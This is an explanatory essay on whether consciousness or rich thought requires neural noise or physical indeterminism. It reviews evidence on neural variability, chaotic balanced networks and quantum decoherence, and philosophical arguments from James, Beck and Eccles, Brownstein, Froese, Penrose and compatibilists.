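# Whether consciousness or rich thought requires noise

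## What noise and consciousness mean here, and how noisy brains are

Neural noise is irregular variation in the activity of nerve cells that carries no information about the stimulus or task under study. It occurs throughout the nervous system. If an experimenter shows an animal the same picture a hundred times, the number and timing of electrical pulses from a cell in its visual cortex vary slightly each time. In an interview, Nautilus' *Why the Brain Is So Noisy* (2019), Matthias Kaschube, who models brain activity at the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies, contrasted this variation with computers, which return the same output whenever they get the same input. Engineers build digital circuits to absorb small electrical fluctuations before these can alter a result.

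Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether this difference matters to the mind. Some hold that experience is made possible by randomness, or by physical events not being fixed in advance. Others argue that adding noise to a network could not make it any more conscious. A more practical debate is about whether brains and artificial networks need random variation to produce varied and original ideas. Answering one question does not settle the other, since noise could be useful for thought and have nothing to do with experience.

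### Experience, thought and function

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Rolls (2020), in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, describes it as subjective feeling, what it feels like to have a perception or an emotion, and gives reportability as the main criterion for its presence in humans. This criterion works tolerably well for adults who can talk, but much less well for animals and machines, so judgments about them have to rely heavily on theory.

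Richness of thought is the range, novelty and flexibility of the thoughts or solutions a system can reach. A person who can think of forty unrelated uses for a brick shows more of it than someone who can think of only five, all of them kinds of wall. An observer can measure this without knowing whether the thoughts come with any feeling. A search program may produce thousands of novel designs without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything. Intense experience may also occur with almost no range of thought, as in severe pain.

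Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Pain, on this view, is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress and avoidance, so anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The view has allowed for chance since its early days, when Hilary Putnam compared minds to probabilistic automata, abstract machines whose present state and input determine only how likely each next state is.

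### Noise, randomness, indeterminism, chaos and pseudorandomness

Much of the disagreement about noise comes from running together five ideas.

What counts as noise depends on which signal someone is looking for. For example, a visual cell's firing changes when the animal wakes up. A researcher studying vision would treat that change as noise, while one studying arousal would treat it as signal.

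A sequence is statistically random when its items occur with the expected frequencies and no pattern in them helps predict the next one. The known digits of pi pass the usual tests for this, although arithmetic fixes every digit. The word "stochastic" likewise applies to any process that scientists describe with probabilities, whether or not the underlying physics is deterministic.

Indeterminism is the claim that the complete present state of the world and the laws of nature leave more than one next state possible. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, radioactive decay is an example, because nothing about an atom now determines whether it will decay in the next hour. Some rival interpretations are deterministic, so this example depends on a disputed reading.

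Deterministic chaos looks random but involves no chance. For example, a series can start with a number between 0 and 1, with each new value calculated by multiplying the current value by one minus itself and then by four. Two series that start a millionth apart typically lose all resemblance within about twenty steps, because the gap roughly doubles each time. Someone who knew the starting number exactly could predict the whole series, but knowing it to six decimal places would not be enough to predict the thirtieth value.

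A pseudorandom sequence comes from a deterministic procedure that starts from a chosen number, the seed, and yields output that passes tests for randomness. Video games use such procedures to build landscapes, and a player who enters the same seed gets the same mountains.

A simple model neuron shows how little the usual measurements distinguish among these. Suppose a unit fires whenever its input plus a random term exceeds a threshold of 1. The input is 0.9, and the random term follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The unit fires when the random term is larger than 0.1, or half a standard deviation, which happens about 31% of the time. Without the random term, it never fires. If the input drops to 0.7, the firing rate falls to about 7%. If the input rises to 1.1, the rate is 69%, whereas a noiseless unit would fire every time. The noise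 makes the response graded instead of all-or-nothing, but it also makes the unit sometimes fail to fire when the input is above the threshold.

The 31% depends only on the shape and width of the distribution. Several very different physical sources could supply it.

| Source of the random term | Does the complete present state fix its next value? | What an exact rerun would give |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom generator | Yes | The same firing, given the same seed |
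| Chaotic deterministic network | Yes | The same firing, if the starting state is identical in every detail |
| Thermal motion of molecules | Yes in classical physics; on an indeterministic reading of quantum mechanics, perhaps not | The same firing in classical physics only |
| Quantum event, on the standard reading | No | Possibly different firing |

### Where the variability comes from

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the cell emits a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels down its output fibre, the axon, to other cells. The voltage depends on ion channels, protein pores that open and close to control the flow of charged atoms.

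Single ion channels open and close at random. In the recordings that Braun (2021) reviews in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, the membrane voltage or the presence of a transmitter molecule sets the probability that a channel opens, but nothing visible determines when it opens. Researchers have found no regularity in the switching, and attempts to explain it as deterministic chaos have failed. The switching depends strongly on temperature, which suggests that Brownian motion, the jostling of molecules by heat, causes it. Braun sees no need to invoke quantum uncertainty.

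Large numbers of channels smooth this out, though never completely. If each channel is open half the time, a patch of 100 channels has 50 open on average, give or take 5, which is a 10% fluctuation. In a patch of 1,000 it is about 3%. The effect of the remaining fluctuation depends on how close the cell is to threshold. Braun describes simulations of one model neuron receiving the same noise at two resting voltages. The noise caused only small voltage fluctuations at −61 millivolts but set off occasional spikes at −53 millivolts. The threshold unit behaves similarly. Noise changes the outcome on nearly a third of trials at an input of 0.9, and on about one in four thousand at 0.3.

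These findings do not establish that brains escape full determinism, though Braun takes them as evidence that they do. In classical physics, the positions and velocities of the molecules determine every collision. Thermal noise is therefore stochastic in the sense that only probabilities describe it usefully, but it is indeterministic only if quantum chance affects the collisions themselves, and the channel recordings cannot show whether it does.

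A second source of noise is the synapse, the junction where a spike in one cell can release transmitter onto the next. Small synapses in the brain often release a single packet of transmitter or none. Kaschube puts the probability that a signal gets across at about one half or less. *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation* (2026) traces neural randomness to channel gating, transmitter release and other microscopic processes, which limit the precision of spike timing and make averaging and error correction worthwhile.

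A cortical neuron's voltage fluctuates noticeably even when its spikes are cut out of the record. *Subthreshold moment analysis of neuronal populations driven by synchronous synaptic inputs* (2025) gives a variance of about 4 to 9 square millivolts in living animals, or a typical swing of 2 to 3 millivolts. Each neuron receives something like 10,000 synaptic contacts, and if those inputs were independent, they should average out and leave the voltage nearly steady. The paper's favoured explanation for the fluctuations is synchrony, since inputs that arrive together do not cancel, however many there are.

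Some apparent noise is also unrecognised signal. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (2025) fitted a model of mouse visual cortex using the visual stimulus, the animal's behaviour and the brain's internal state. The model accounted for 27% of the variability of single neurons and 53% of the variance in the population's averaged activity. The unexplained remainder is an upper limit on the noise, since a fuller model might explain more of the variability.

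Some cells fire with hardly any noise. Noise is usually measured against a Poisson process, in which the chance of a spike at each moment is independent of earlier spikes and the variance of the spike count equals its mean. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice that had learned to feel for objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief windows just after a touch, and the spike counts varied less than in a Poisson process, often reaching the theoretical minimum. Spikes come in whole numbers, so a cell that averages 0.3 spikes per touch must have a variance of at least 0.21, compared with 0.3 for a Poisson process. Noise differs between parts of the cortex and between situations, and experimenters who don't track the animal's movements will overestimate it.

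### One extra spike in rat cortex

Repeating a stimulus and measuring how much the responses vary cannot separate noise from unrecognised signal. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, instead looked for a lower bound on "intrinsic noise", which they defined as variability that comes from random events such as channel gating and transmitter release and carries no information. They imagined a deterministic network that receives the same input twice, with one neuron firing one extra spike the second time. If that spike causes, on average, more than one extra spike among the neurons it feeds, the disturbance grows and the two runs diverge, whereas if it causes fewer than one, the disturbance dies away.

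London and colleagues estimated how many extra spikes a single spike causes by multiplying the number of neurons each neuron connects to by the probability that one synaptic input makes the receiving neuron fire an extra spike. Anatomical studies put the number of connections at roughly 1,500, give or take 500. To measure the probability, they recorded from 40 neurons in layer 5 of the barrel cortex, the region that processes whisker input, in anaesthetised rats. They injected tiny pulses of current shaped like natural synaptic currents and counted spikes in the 5 milliseconds after each pulse. The effect was practically invisible on any single trial, but many trials together showed a clear peak in firing. The probability of an extra spike rose by 0.061 per picocoulomb of injected charge. A natural input delivers about 0.31 picocoulombs, so it causes an extra spike with probability 0.019.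 Multiplying by 1,500 connections gives 28 extra spikes, with an uncertainty of 13 either way.

Growth at that rate would produce some 17 million extra spikes in five steps. This growth does not continue, because the disturbance also activates inhibitory neurons, and extra and missing spikes begin to cancel. The network settles into activity that differs in detail from that of the undisturbed run but stays at about the same overall level.

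A second experiment tested the prediction directly. The team triggered single spikes in ten neurons, using 13,000 stimuli in all, while a 16-site probe recorded nearby cells. The first experiment implied that one spike should raise a nearby neuron's firing rate by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. The measured rise, over the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, was 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second. The agreement is good for such a small effect, and it matters because the figure of 28 otherwise depends on a chain of separate estimates.

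London and colleagues then used the growth rate to calculate how much a neuron's voltage must vary from trial to trial through intrinsic noise alone, and got 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. With that much variation, a neuron can time a spike precisely only if its voltage jumps steeply. In recordings from nine cells, jumps steep enough for one-millisecond precision occurred about once in 10,000 seconds. They concluded that the cortex probably relies on a rate code, in which the average firing rate of a large population carries the information and no single spike matters much. An extra spike does change later activity a great deal, but they argue that the network cannot use it as a message because the later pattern does not reveal which spike caused the change.

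The calculated range deserves some caution because its upper part exceeds the total voltage swing of 2 to 3 millivolts in the recordings mentioned earlier. Either the true figure lies near the bottom of the range or the conditions were not comparable. London and colleagues acknowledge that anaesthesia may have made steep voltage jumps rarer than they are in waking animals, and that their analysis assumed that inputs simply add up, which they do not always do in a neuron's branches. They also limit their conclusion to slowly varying stimuli and higher-order computation. They allow that timing may be precise when a sudden touch sends a wave of activity through the cortex, the situation in which Hires and colleagues found so little noise.

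Small disturbances can also affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* discusses an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents detected the electrical stimulation of a single neuron in the barrel cortex, though the stimulation made the neuron fire a rapid train of spikes, not just one.

The network in London and colleagues' argument is imagined to be deterministic apart from one event, which is the important feature for the debate about indeterminism. The 28 extra spikes measure amplification, and they would follow whether the first spike came from quantum chance, heat or the experimenter's electrode.

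### Irregular firing without chance

A network can fire irregularly without even that one random event. *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky, 1996) and *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits* (van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky, 1998) analyse large networks in which some units excite their neighbours and others inhibit them, through sparse, strong connections. The units fire irregularly, much like a Poisson process, even though the input from outside is perfectly regular.

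Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose that in a short interval a unit receives about 400 excitatory pulses, each worth one twentieth of the threshold. Together they add up to 20 times the threshold, so without inhibition the unit would fire at its maximum rate. Inhibition of about the same size cancels nearly all of this input but leaves its random fluctuations. If the pulses arrive irregularly, their number varies by about 20 (the square root of 400), which is enough to equal the threshold. The unit therefore stays near its threshold and fires when a fluctuation pushes it over. These fluctuations come from other units, which fire irregularly for the same reason. The balance emerges from the feedback over a wide range of settings, so it doesn't have to be tuned by hand.

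Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky also showed that the state is chaotic. A tiny change in the starting condition soon produces a different pattern of spikes, though repeating the condition exactly would reproduce every spike. The network's own deterministic activity replaces the Gaussian term in the threshold unit. The idea has been central to how researchers interpret cortical activity for three decades, according to *A theory for self-sustained balanced states in absence of strong external currents* (2025). Theorists have since found that the balance can sustain itself without strong external input if the synapses between excitatory neurons weaken briefly with use.

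Irregular spiking is therefore not evidence of indeterminism, or even good evidence of chaos. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) simulated balanced networks and varied how abruptly each model neuron launches into a spike. They tracked the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearly identical states of the network move apart; a positive value means chaos. As the launch became more abrupt, the exponent rose, peaked and then declined. Beyond a critical point the networks became stable, except where excitation was strong enough to keep them chaotic. The distribution of firing rates and the irregularity of the spike trains hardly changed throughout, so those statistics alone could not show whether a network was chaotic or stable.

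In real cortex, ion channels and synapses almost certainly add small random disturbances that the circuit then amplifies. No one knows how much of the variability would remain if the microscopic noise were silenced and the circuit kept running, and that experiment can't yet be done in a living brain.

### Quantum events and the spike

If indeterminism matters to the mind, and physics allows it only in quantum mechanics, then quantum events must affect what neurons do. All chemistry is quantum mechanical, including that of ion channels, but this alone doesn't make neurons unpredictable, just as it doesn't make a wristwatch unpredictable. The stronger proposals concern quantum coherence, in which a system remains in a superposition, a combination of distinct states, long enough to compute with it. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes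 that help cells keep their shape.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long such superpositions could last. They end through decoherence, in which surrounding particles disturb a superposition and in effect carry off information about which state the system is in, so that the combination stops having observable effects. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A superposition of firing and resting would need those ions to be both inside and outside the cell at once, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. Tegmark considered collisions with other ions and water molecules, as well as the electrical pull of ions farther away, and found that such a superposition would last around 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A superposition of excitations in microtubules would last around 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neural processes take between a thousandth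 and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer than either superposition would last.

Koch and Hepp (2006), in *Quantum mechanics in the brain*, asked whether neurons have enough computing power to explain consciousness or whether the brain has scope for quantum computation. Their objection to quantum computation is also decoherence, because quantum states need isolation and the brain is warm, wet tissue in constant contact with its surroundings. Jedlicka (2017), in *Revisiting Quantum Brain Hypothesis*, cites them in judging that the nervous system very likely cannot show large-scale entanglement, superposition or tunnelling.

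Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2000) defended the microtubule proposal in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. They objected that Tegmark's calculation modelled a travelling kink in two places at once, which is not the superposition that the proposal involves. *Quantum Models of Mind* notes that they accepted his result for whole neurons. So the disagreement is confined to microtubules, and there are few arguments left for the idea that a neuron computes by firing and resting at once.

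Decoherence stops the alternatives from interfering with one another, but on the standard interpretation one of them still occurs at random. Tegmark's argument therefore leaves open the possibility that quantum chance supplies some of the brain's noise. *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics* accepts that neural networks cannot be quantum computers but argues that this does not make them classical, because the number of ions that cross the membrane may differ by one or two for quantum reasons.

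Quantum randomness can plainly have an effect in the eye, because photons arrive at random and in very dim light this limits what an animal can see. Inside the brain, the evidence is indirect and an effect is hard to establish. Schlosshauer (2005), in *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics*, points out that some 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons firing several times a second produce far more everyday unpredictability than pure quantum uncertainty does. That is probably right about the relative sizes, but even a small disturbance can matter in a circuit that amplifies small differences. If one spike leads to 28 more, a quantum event that tipped a single channel in a neuron close to threshold could in principle alter the activity of a whole region. The result would look exactly like that of a thermal event, and no known recording could tell the two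 apart.

### Necessary, sufficient, helpful or irrelevant

Anyone who claims that noise is necessary for experience has to choose which kind of noise they mean, because the claim changes with it. If experience requires indeterminism, then replacing every random event in a brain with a pseudorandom one from the same distribution would abolish experience without changing the statistics of the spikes. This strong version excludes ordinary computers and is very hard to test. Someone who finds that result hard to believe may still think that experience requires some variability or chaos. This weaker version is easier to test, but it excludes hardly anything, since a computer with a seeded random number generator or a simulated balanced network can have those properties.

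It is implausible that any kind of noise is sufficient for consciousness by itself. A warm resistor has thermal noise, and a lump of uranium has many quantum events. Anyone who defends the idea has to add conditions about how the system is organised, and the organisation may then explain consciousness without the noise.

The claim that noise is helpful is weaker, and it is mostly about thought. The threshold unit with input 0.9 can detect that input only with noise, and Kaschube suggests that noise may similarly help a brain search among possible interpretations of a scene. Only the statistics of the noise matter for such benefits, so pseudorandom numbers would work as well as quantum events. Noise can also help without being indispensable. If the unit's threshold were lowered to 0.85, it would detect the same input every time without noise.

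Those who think noise is irrelevant to experience usually regard it as a disturbance that a conscious system has to withstand. In *Implications of Noise on Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kraikivski (2021) modelled a conscious percept as a fixed relation among several processes that regulate one another, added random fluctuations, and measured how much they blurred the rhythm of the whole system. The blurring decreased with each doubling from two to four to eight processes, so the larger systems preserved the relation better despite the noise. Because the model assumes from the start that the percept is this relation, it cannot test whether the fluctuations contribute anything to experience.

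An argument that noise is irrelevant also has to cover every kind of noise its opponents might mean. Showing that pseudorandom numbers add nothing to experience would not count against the claim that consciousness requires indeterminism, because proponents of that claim already accept this.

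## The view that indeterminism is what lets consciousness act

Those who think that consciousness requires indeterminism, and not merely variable activity, usually argue from what consciousness does. The argument has four steps.

1. Conscious experience makes a difference to behaviour. A cook drops a hot pan because it hurts.
2. In a deterministic system, the complete physical state at one moment and the laws of nature settle every later physical state.
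3. If the physical state settles everything that will happen, experience has nothing left to contribute.
4. A system whose experience makes a difference must therefore have some outcomes that its physical state leaves open.

Most people accept the first step. Those who reject it are epiphenomenalists, who think experience is a by-product of brain activity and has no effects. The second step only states what determinism means. Most of the dispute is about the third, which assumes that experience is additional to the physical state.

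Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, turned the argument into a series of theorems. He supposes that the brain produces the mind but remains distinct from it, and that the brain and its surroundings obey ordinary differential equations, which fix a system's future exactly from its starting state. Only physical quantities appear in the equations. He then imagines calculating the brain's future twice, once on the assumption that it produces experiences and once on the assumption that it doesn't. Both calculations use the same equations and the same starting state, so they agree, and subtracting one from the other leaves zero. Georgiev thinks this result must be wrong about the real world, because a mind with no effects could not have evolved by natural selection. At least one of the assumptions must then be false. (He calls the view he is attacking "functionalism",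 but functionalism in the usual sense does not treat a mental state as a separate product of the brain.)

He then adds chance, using a chaotic equation that receives a random push of 1, 0 or −1 at each unit of time. Over 20 units there are 21 pushes, so the probability that two runs from the same starting state match exactly is about one in ten billion. Georgiev thinks this variation leaves room for a mind to choose among the outcomes.

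But the two subtractions compare different things. The deterministic one compares a run with experience to a run without it. The random one compares two runs with different random outcomes, which would differ even if nobody were conscious. If the sequence of pushes stays the same and only the experience is removed, the difference is again zero. Georgiev concedes that the difference need not come from the mind, and that a further postulate would be needed for the mind to pick the outcomes. He dislikes that postulate, comparing it to fairies that emerge from the brain and decide its next state, and he asks what would stop Alice's mind from acting on Bob's brain. He instead identifies the mind with the quantum state of the brain and treats each quantum jump as a choice.

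Open outcomes are therefore at most a precondition for the kind of influence the argument's defenders have in mind. The defenders still have to say where that influence enters and what it changes.

### James and the loaded dice

The psychologist William James gave an early answer to Thomas Huxley, William Clifford and others who held that people are conscious automata. Huxley had compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it.

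In *Are We Automata?* (1879), James described a trade-off in the design of nervous systems. One that responds reliably can respond to only a few things. For example, a frog without its cerebral hemispheres croaks once for each pinch. One that responds to very slight differences must be poised among many possible responses, so a slight cause can tip it the wrong way. James compared such a brain to dice thrown forever on a table. Unless something loads them, high numbers will come up no more often than low ones. He suggested that consciousness "produces nothing, it only alters the proportions", loading the dice by attending to some of the possibilities the brain offers and suppressing the others.

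He offered several kinds of circumstantial evidence. Consciousness is most intense when a person hesitates, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes a habit. Animals with brain injuries often recover over days, as if something were correcting their mistakes. Pleasant things also tend to benefit an animal and painful things tend to harm it. This makes sense if pleasure and pain guide behaviour, since otherwise burning might just as well feel pleasant.

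The point about pleasure and pain is a good one, but it supports only the first step of the argument, that experience does something, and not the claim that experience needs undetermined outcomes. By "accidental" James meant that the causes are too small to detect, like those that determine which side of a mountain ridge a raindrop runs down. Deterministic chaos would provide all the instability he described. Learning can also lead an unstable brain to favour useful responses, without help from outside physics, by strengthening the connections that led to food or safety. James partly anticipated this objection near the end of the essay, where he allowed that better knowledge might show that an unstable brain acts appropriately on average.

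In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James admitted that he could not explain how consciousness strengthens or weakens nerve currents. He quoted Charles Mercier's challenge to imagine the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together, and answered that since Hume it had been just as hard to imagine anything binding them. That is a fair reply to someone who finds mental causes uniquely mysterious, but it does not explain how consciousness could influence a deterministic brain, where tiny physical causes already settle each outcome. A separate mind could change an outcome only by overriding one of those causes. Quantum mechanics, on its standard reading, seemed to offer a way around this problem because it leaves some events with no sufficient physical cause to override.

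### Transmitter release

In *Quantum aspects of brain activity and the role of consciousness* (1992), the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that consciousness influences exocytosis, the release of transmitter at a synapse. An arriving spike often fails to trigger this release. Beck and Eccles modelled the trigger as quantum tunnelling, in which a particle gets through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. They suggested that a conscious intention briefly raises the probability of release.

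The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) says the moving part must have an effective mass below that of about ten electrons, or heat would overwhelm the quantum effect. The event lasts at most about a trillionth of a second, at least a thousand times shorter than cellular processes. The model yields release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with measurements. This is weak support, since the range covers most possible values and heat could presumably produce it too.

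The model involves minds only through an added assumption that intentions change the probability of release, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption was not justified further. Mental activity goes with the coordinated firing of thousands of neurons, whereas independent random changes at single synapses would simply make the network noisier. Beck later suggested that stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a weak signal to cross a threshold, might produce order from these changes, but the problem remains unsolved. An intention to lift an arm would have to favour release at the right thousands of synapses without affecting the others. People do not know which of their neurons are about to fire, and Georgiev considers this a serious objection to any theory in which the mind selects brain states from outside.

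Critics also objected that a non-material mind could not move matter without violating the conservation of energy. Eccles replied in *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex* that they were relying on nineteenth-century physics. He was partly right, because shifting the odds between two outcomes of equal energy need not add energy. But quantum mechanics fixes those odds, so a mind that shifted them would violate quantum mechanics instead.

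### Amplifying small events into speech

A quantum event matters to behaviour only if its effects grow. *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (Brownstein, 2025) makes such growth a requirement for consciousness that affects behaviour. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Brownstein's main argument is that people talk and write about their qualia, so information about qualia must somehow get into the physical world. He imagines an island whose inhabitants are physically like humans but have never experienced anything. If qualia had no effects, the islanders would still develop a language for describing sensations, and he thinks this extremely unlikely. He concludes that qualia steer quantum outcomes, which would require modifying the Born rule, the rule in quantum mechanics that gives the probability of each outcome.

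He derives a test for consciousness from this idea. A simulation takes the final state of a system that has just made statements about its experience, traces the motion back to the starting state, slightly alters the microscopic details, and runs forwards again. If the statements disappear, they depended on finely tuned details, which Brownstein interprets as a sign that qualia influenced the process. If they reappear, the system was probably not conscious. He compares this to a billiards player who pockets every ball with a single stroke. Tracing the balls backwards would lead to an ordinary-looking strike, but the slightest change to that strike would ruin the result.

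A computer made of falling dominoes fails the test, since turning a domino by a degree or two does not change the output. A Turing machine, the abstract model of a computer, also fails because it has no microscopic details to change. Brownstein thinks that present-day computers fail for the same reason as the dominoes. Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig use a more general theorem to reach a similar conclusion about computer chips. Brownstein allows that a computer with suitable amplification might be conscious, but he treats amplification as necessary but not sufficient. If it were sufficient, a lottery machine would be conscious, because it amplifies tiny differences in the positions of its balls.

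The test has a more serious problem when applied to people. Someone who says on Monday that the sky looks blue will say so again on Tuesday, although the molecules in their brain have moved about enormously. London and colleagues estimate that one spike leads to 28 more, which implies that the detailed pattern of firing changes very easily, but reports of experience seem to survive such changes. If the reports also survived the perturbation in the simulation, the test would classify humans as probably not conscious. Brownstein predicts that they would vanish, on the grounds that ordinary physics makes such statements improbable, but that is the point in dispute. A brain that keeps track of its own perceptual states would have something to report about them, and evolution might well favour that ability. This does not explain why the states feel like anything, but it gives the islanders a physical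 reason to talk as they do.

Brownstein's argument depends heavily on assumptions about the brain. For example, he finds it puzzling that people who see red and blue light together for the first time perceive purple straight away, without having learned to, and he suggests that the information comes from qualia. But people inherit the same three types of colour receptor and broadly similar wiring behind them, which explains why they sort colours alike, whatever explains how purple feels.

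### Irruption theory

The cognitive scientist Tom Froese, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, looks for the influence of consciousness in the activity of the whole brain. Feehly's *Consciousness may be more than the brain's output* describes Froese's irruption theory, which holds that bursts of neural entropy during mental or physical effort are traces of the conscious mind's influence. Entropy here is Claude Shannon's measure of how unpredictable a signal is. On Froese's account, instruments cannot detect the mind directly, so its influence looks like unpredictability. He thinks mind and matter belong to one reality, rather than being two separate substances, and that part of this reality is hidden from outside observers.

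Froese suggests that the mind's contribution is useful because it pushes the brain into states it would not otherwise reach. Noise from any source might do the same, and the physicist Tim Palmer has proposed that brains use noise in creative thinking.

The theory also reverses James's picture. James thought that consciousness kept an erratic brain on course, which should lower the entropy of the brain's responses, just as loading a die makes its throws more predictable. A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits per throw, while one that shows six half the time has only 2.16. Froese instead expects effort to raise neural entropy. The two views could be reconciled if the mind raised the entropy of brain activity while making behaviour more orderly, but a theorist would have to specify when entropy should rise and when it should fall. Otherwise either change would count as evidence that the mind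 is at work.

### Why Penrose's claim is different

Roger Penrose claims that conscious thought is not computable, though he is often listed among people who think that consciousness depends on quantum randomness. A process is computable if a step-by-step procedure can work out what it does. Penrose's main argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there are true statements that the system cannot prove. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see the truth of such statements, so their understanding cannot consist in following an algorithm. The standard objection is that mathematicians would first have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and they may not know this.

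Penrose wants a non-computable process, and adding randomness to an algorithm would not provide one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computers can implement random processes, so a collapse of the quantum state that followed fixed probabilities would still be computable in the relevant sense. Penrose therefore looks for a new physical process in which gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse, and he has sketched some ideas about how it might be non-computable. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff locate this process in microtubules, where it faces Tegmark's objection about decoherence.

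A non-computable process could be deterministic. Its laws could fix a single next state for every present state, even though no algorithm could compute it. Evidence for Penrose's view would therefore not show that consciousness needs chance, and finding quantum noise in neurons would not support his view.

### A dilemma about probabilities

The other proposals face a dilemma. Physics assigns probabilities to the outcomes it leaves open, and when consciousness acts, those probabilities either stay the same or change.

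Suppose that a quantum event in someone's brain decides between tea and coffee, and that physics gives each a probability of one half. If the choices keep to those odds, no one can tell from a record of them that a mind was involved. The choices must match the odds in each physical state of the brain, not only overall. For example, suppose the mind picks tea on every cold day and coffee on every warm day, in a place where half the days are cold. The overall split is even, but the brain registers the temperature, so its physical state differs between cold and warm days. If physics still gives tea a probability of one half on a cold day, choosing it every time violates the odds. The same applies to any reason that leaves a mark in the brain, including a memory or a feeling of thirst. To keep the physical odds in every case, the choices would have to be unrelated to all of these, and they would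 then look like coin tosses.

This raises an old worry about free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that randomness is a problem for goal-directed action even if it seems to make room for freedom. *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates* raises the related objection that if random fluctuations in the brain set off spontaneous movements, those actions would have little to do with the ability of consciousness to make its own choice.

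Georgiev's theory offers a possible reply. If the mind is the quantum state of the brain, its learned habits and preferences can shape the probabilities, and the quantum jump is what a choice looks like from outside. A strong preference would give one outcome a probability close to 1. This view is consistent with the ordinary statistics, but for that reason the statistics cannot support it. It also requires that quantum states actually collapse. Georgiev accepts that the universe evolves deterministically in interpretations without collapse, so his theorems about deterministic brains would apply there too.

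Alternatively, consciousness could change the probabilities. The variation would then carry information about a person's intentions, so it would no longer be noise, and present physics would be incomplete. The physicist Henry Stapp moved towards this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insisted for years that his theory left standard quantum mechanics unchanged. In that theory, attention prolongs patterns of brain activity that serve as templates for action. In 2015 he proposed instead that observers' values bias quantum outcomes in a positive or negative direction. Beck and Eccles also need such a bias, because they propose that intentions raise the probability of release, and Brownstein says that the Born rule must change.

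Proponents can reply that the evidence for the Born rule comes from atoms and photons, not from people making decisions. This is a fair point, and a physical theory could turn out to be incomplete. Still, nobody has found an exception to the rule, and proponents have not yet predicted how large the deviations should be.

Changing the probabilities would also undermine the conclusion that consciousness needs indeterminism. Once mental influences are part of the laws, the complete state of the world includes the mental state, and the physical and mental states together could fix every outcome. Brownstein argues for a model of this kind. He mostly works with the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, in which particles have definite positions and move deterministically. He thinks the system remains deterministic after qualia are added. His theory therefore requires present-day physics to be incomplete,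 but it does not require indeterminism.

### Whether determinism leaves consciousness idle

Compatibilists deny the third step. They hold that conscious decisions can make a difference in a deterministic world because those decisions are part of the process by which one physical state leads to the next.

A key opens a lock because of its shape. The positions and motions of the key's atoms settle everything that happens in the lock, but the shape still has an effect because it is the arrangement of those atoms. If pain is likewise a process in the brain, then pain makes a cook drop a hot pan even if determinism is true. An anaesthetic that removes the pain changes what the cook does, which is ordinary evidence that pain makes a difference.

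Georgiev's subtraction does not work against this view. It would require removing the experience while leaving the brain exactly as it was, which is like removing a key's shape while leaving all its atoms in place. Georgiev himself proves, in his second theorem, that if mind and brain are identical, the mind affects the physical world even under classical determinism. He adds that such a mind lacks free will because it cannot choose how its state develops, but that is a separate objection. The argument started from the more modest claim that experience affects behaviour, which does not require that a person could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances.

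The identity theory also answers the argument from evolution. If pain is a brain process, natural selection can favour pain by favouring that process, so the match James noted between pleasure and benefit is not a coincidence.

Many philosophers reject the identity. They think a brain could in principle be physically the same and have no experience, so experience must be a further fact. They have reason to take the third step seriously, because if the physical state determines everything the brain does, it is hard to see what experience adds. But the same difficulty arises in an indeterministic world, where the physical state fixes the probabilities and the outcome is a matter of chance. Experience still has no effect there unless it alters the probabilities. Indeterminism is therefore unnecessary if experience is physical, and wouldn't be enough on its own if it isn't. It matters only on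 a view that adds a separate mind and changes the laws of physics, or on one that, like Georgiev's theory, counts the chance event itself as the choice.

### What would count as evidence

Irruption theory makes the most easily checked prediction, that periods of greater mental effort should coincide with higher neural entropy. Froese says researchers already use entropy as a sign of mental work, so part of the prediction agrees with existing practice.

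But ordinary neuroscience predicts the same rise. Feehly mentions heat from the brain's metabolism and unmeasured physical variables as conventional explanations. A hard task may also engage more groups of neurons, and a person trying hard may tense muscles, move the eyes or become more alert, all of which alter brain recordings. Entropy also varies between waking, anaesthesia and psychedelic states, so effort is only one influence on it.

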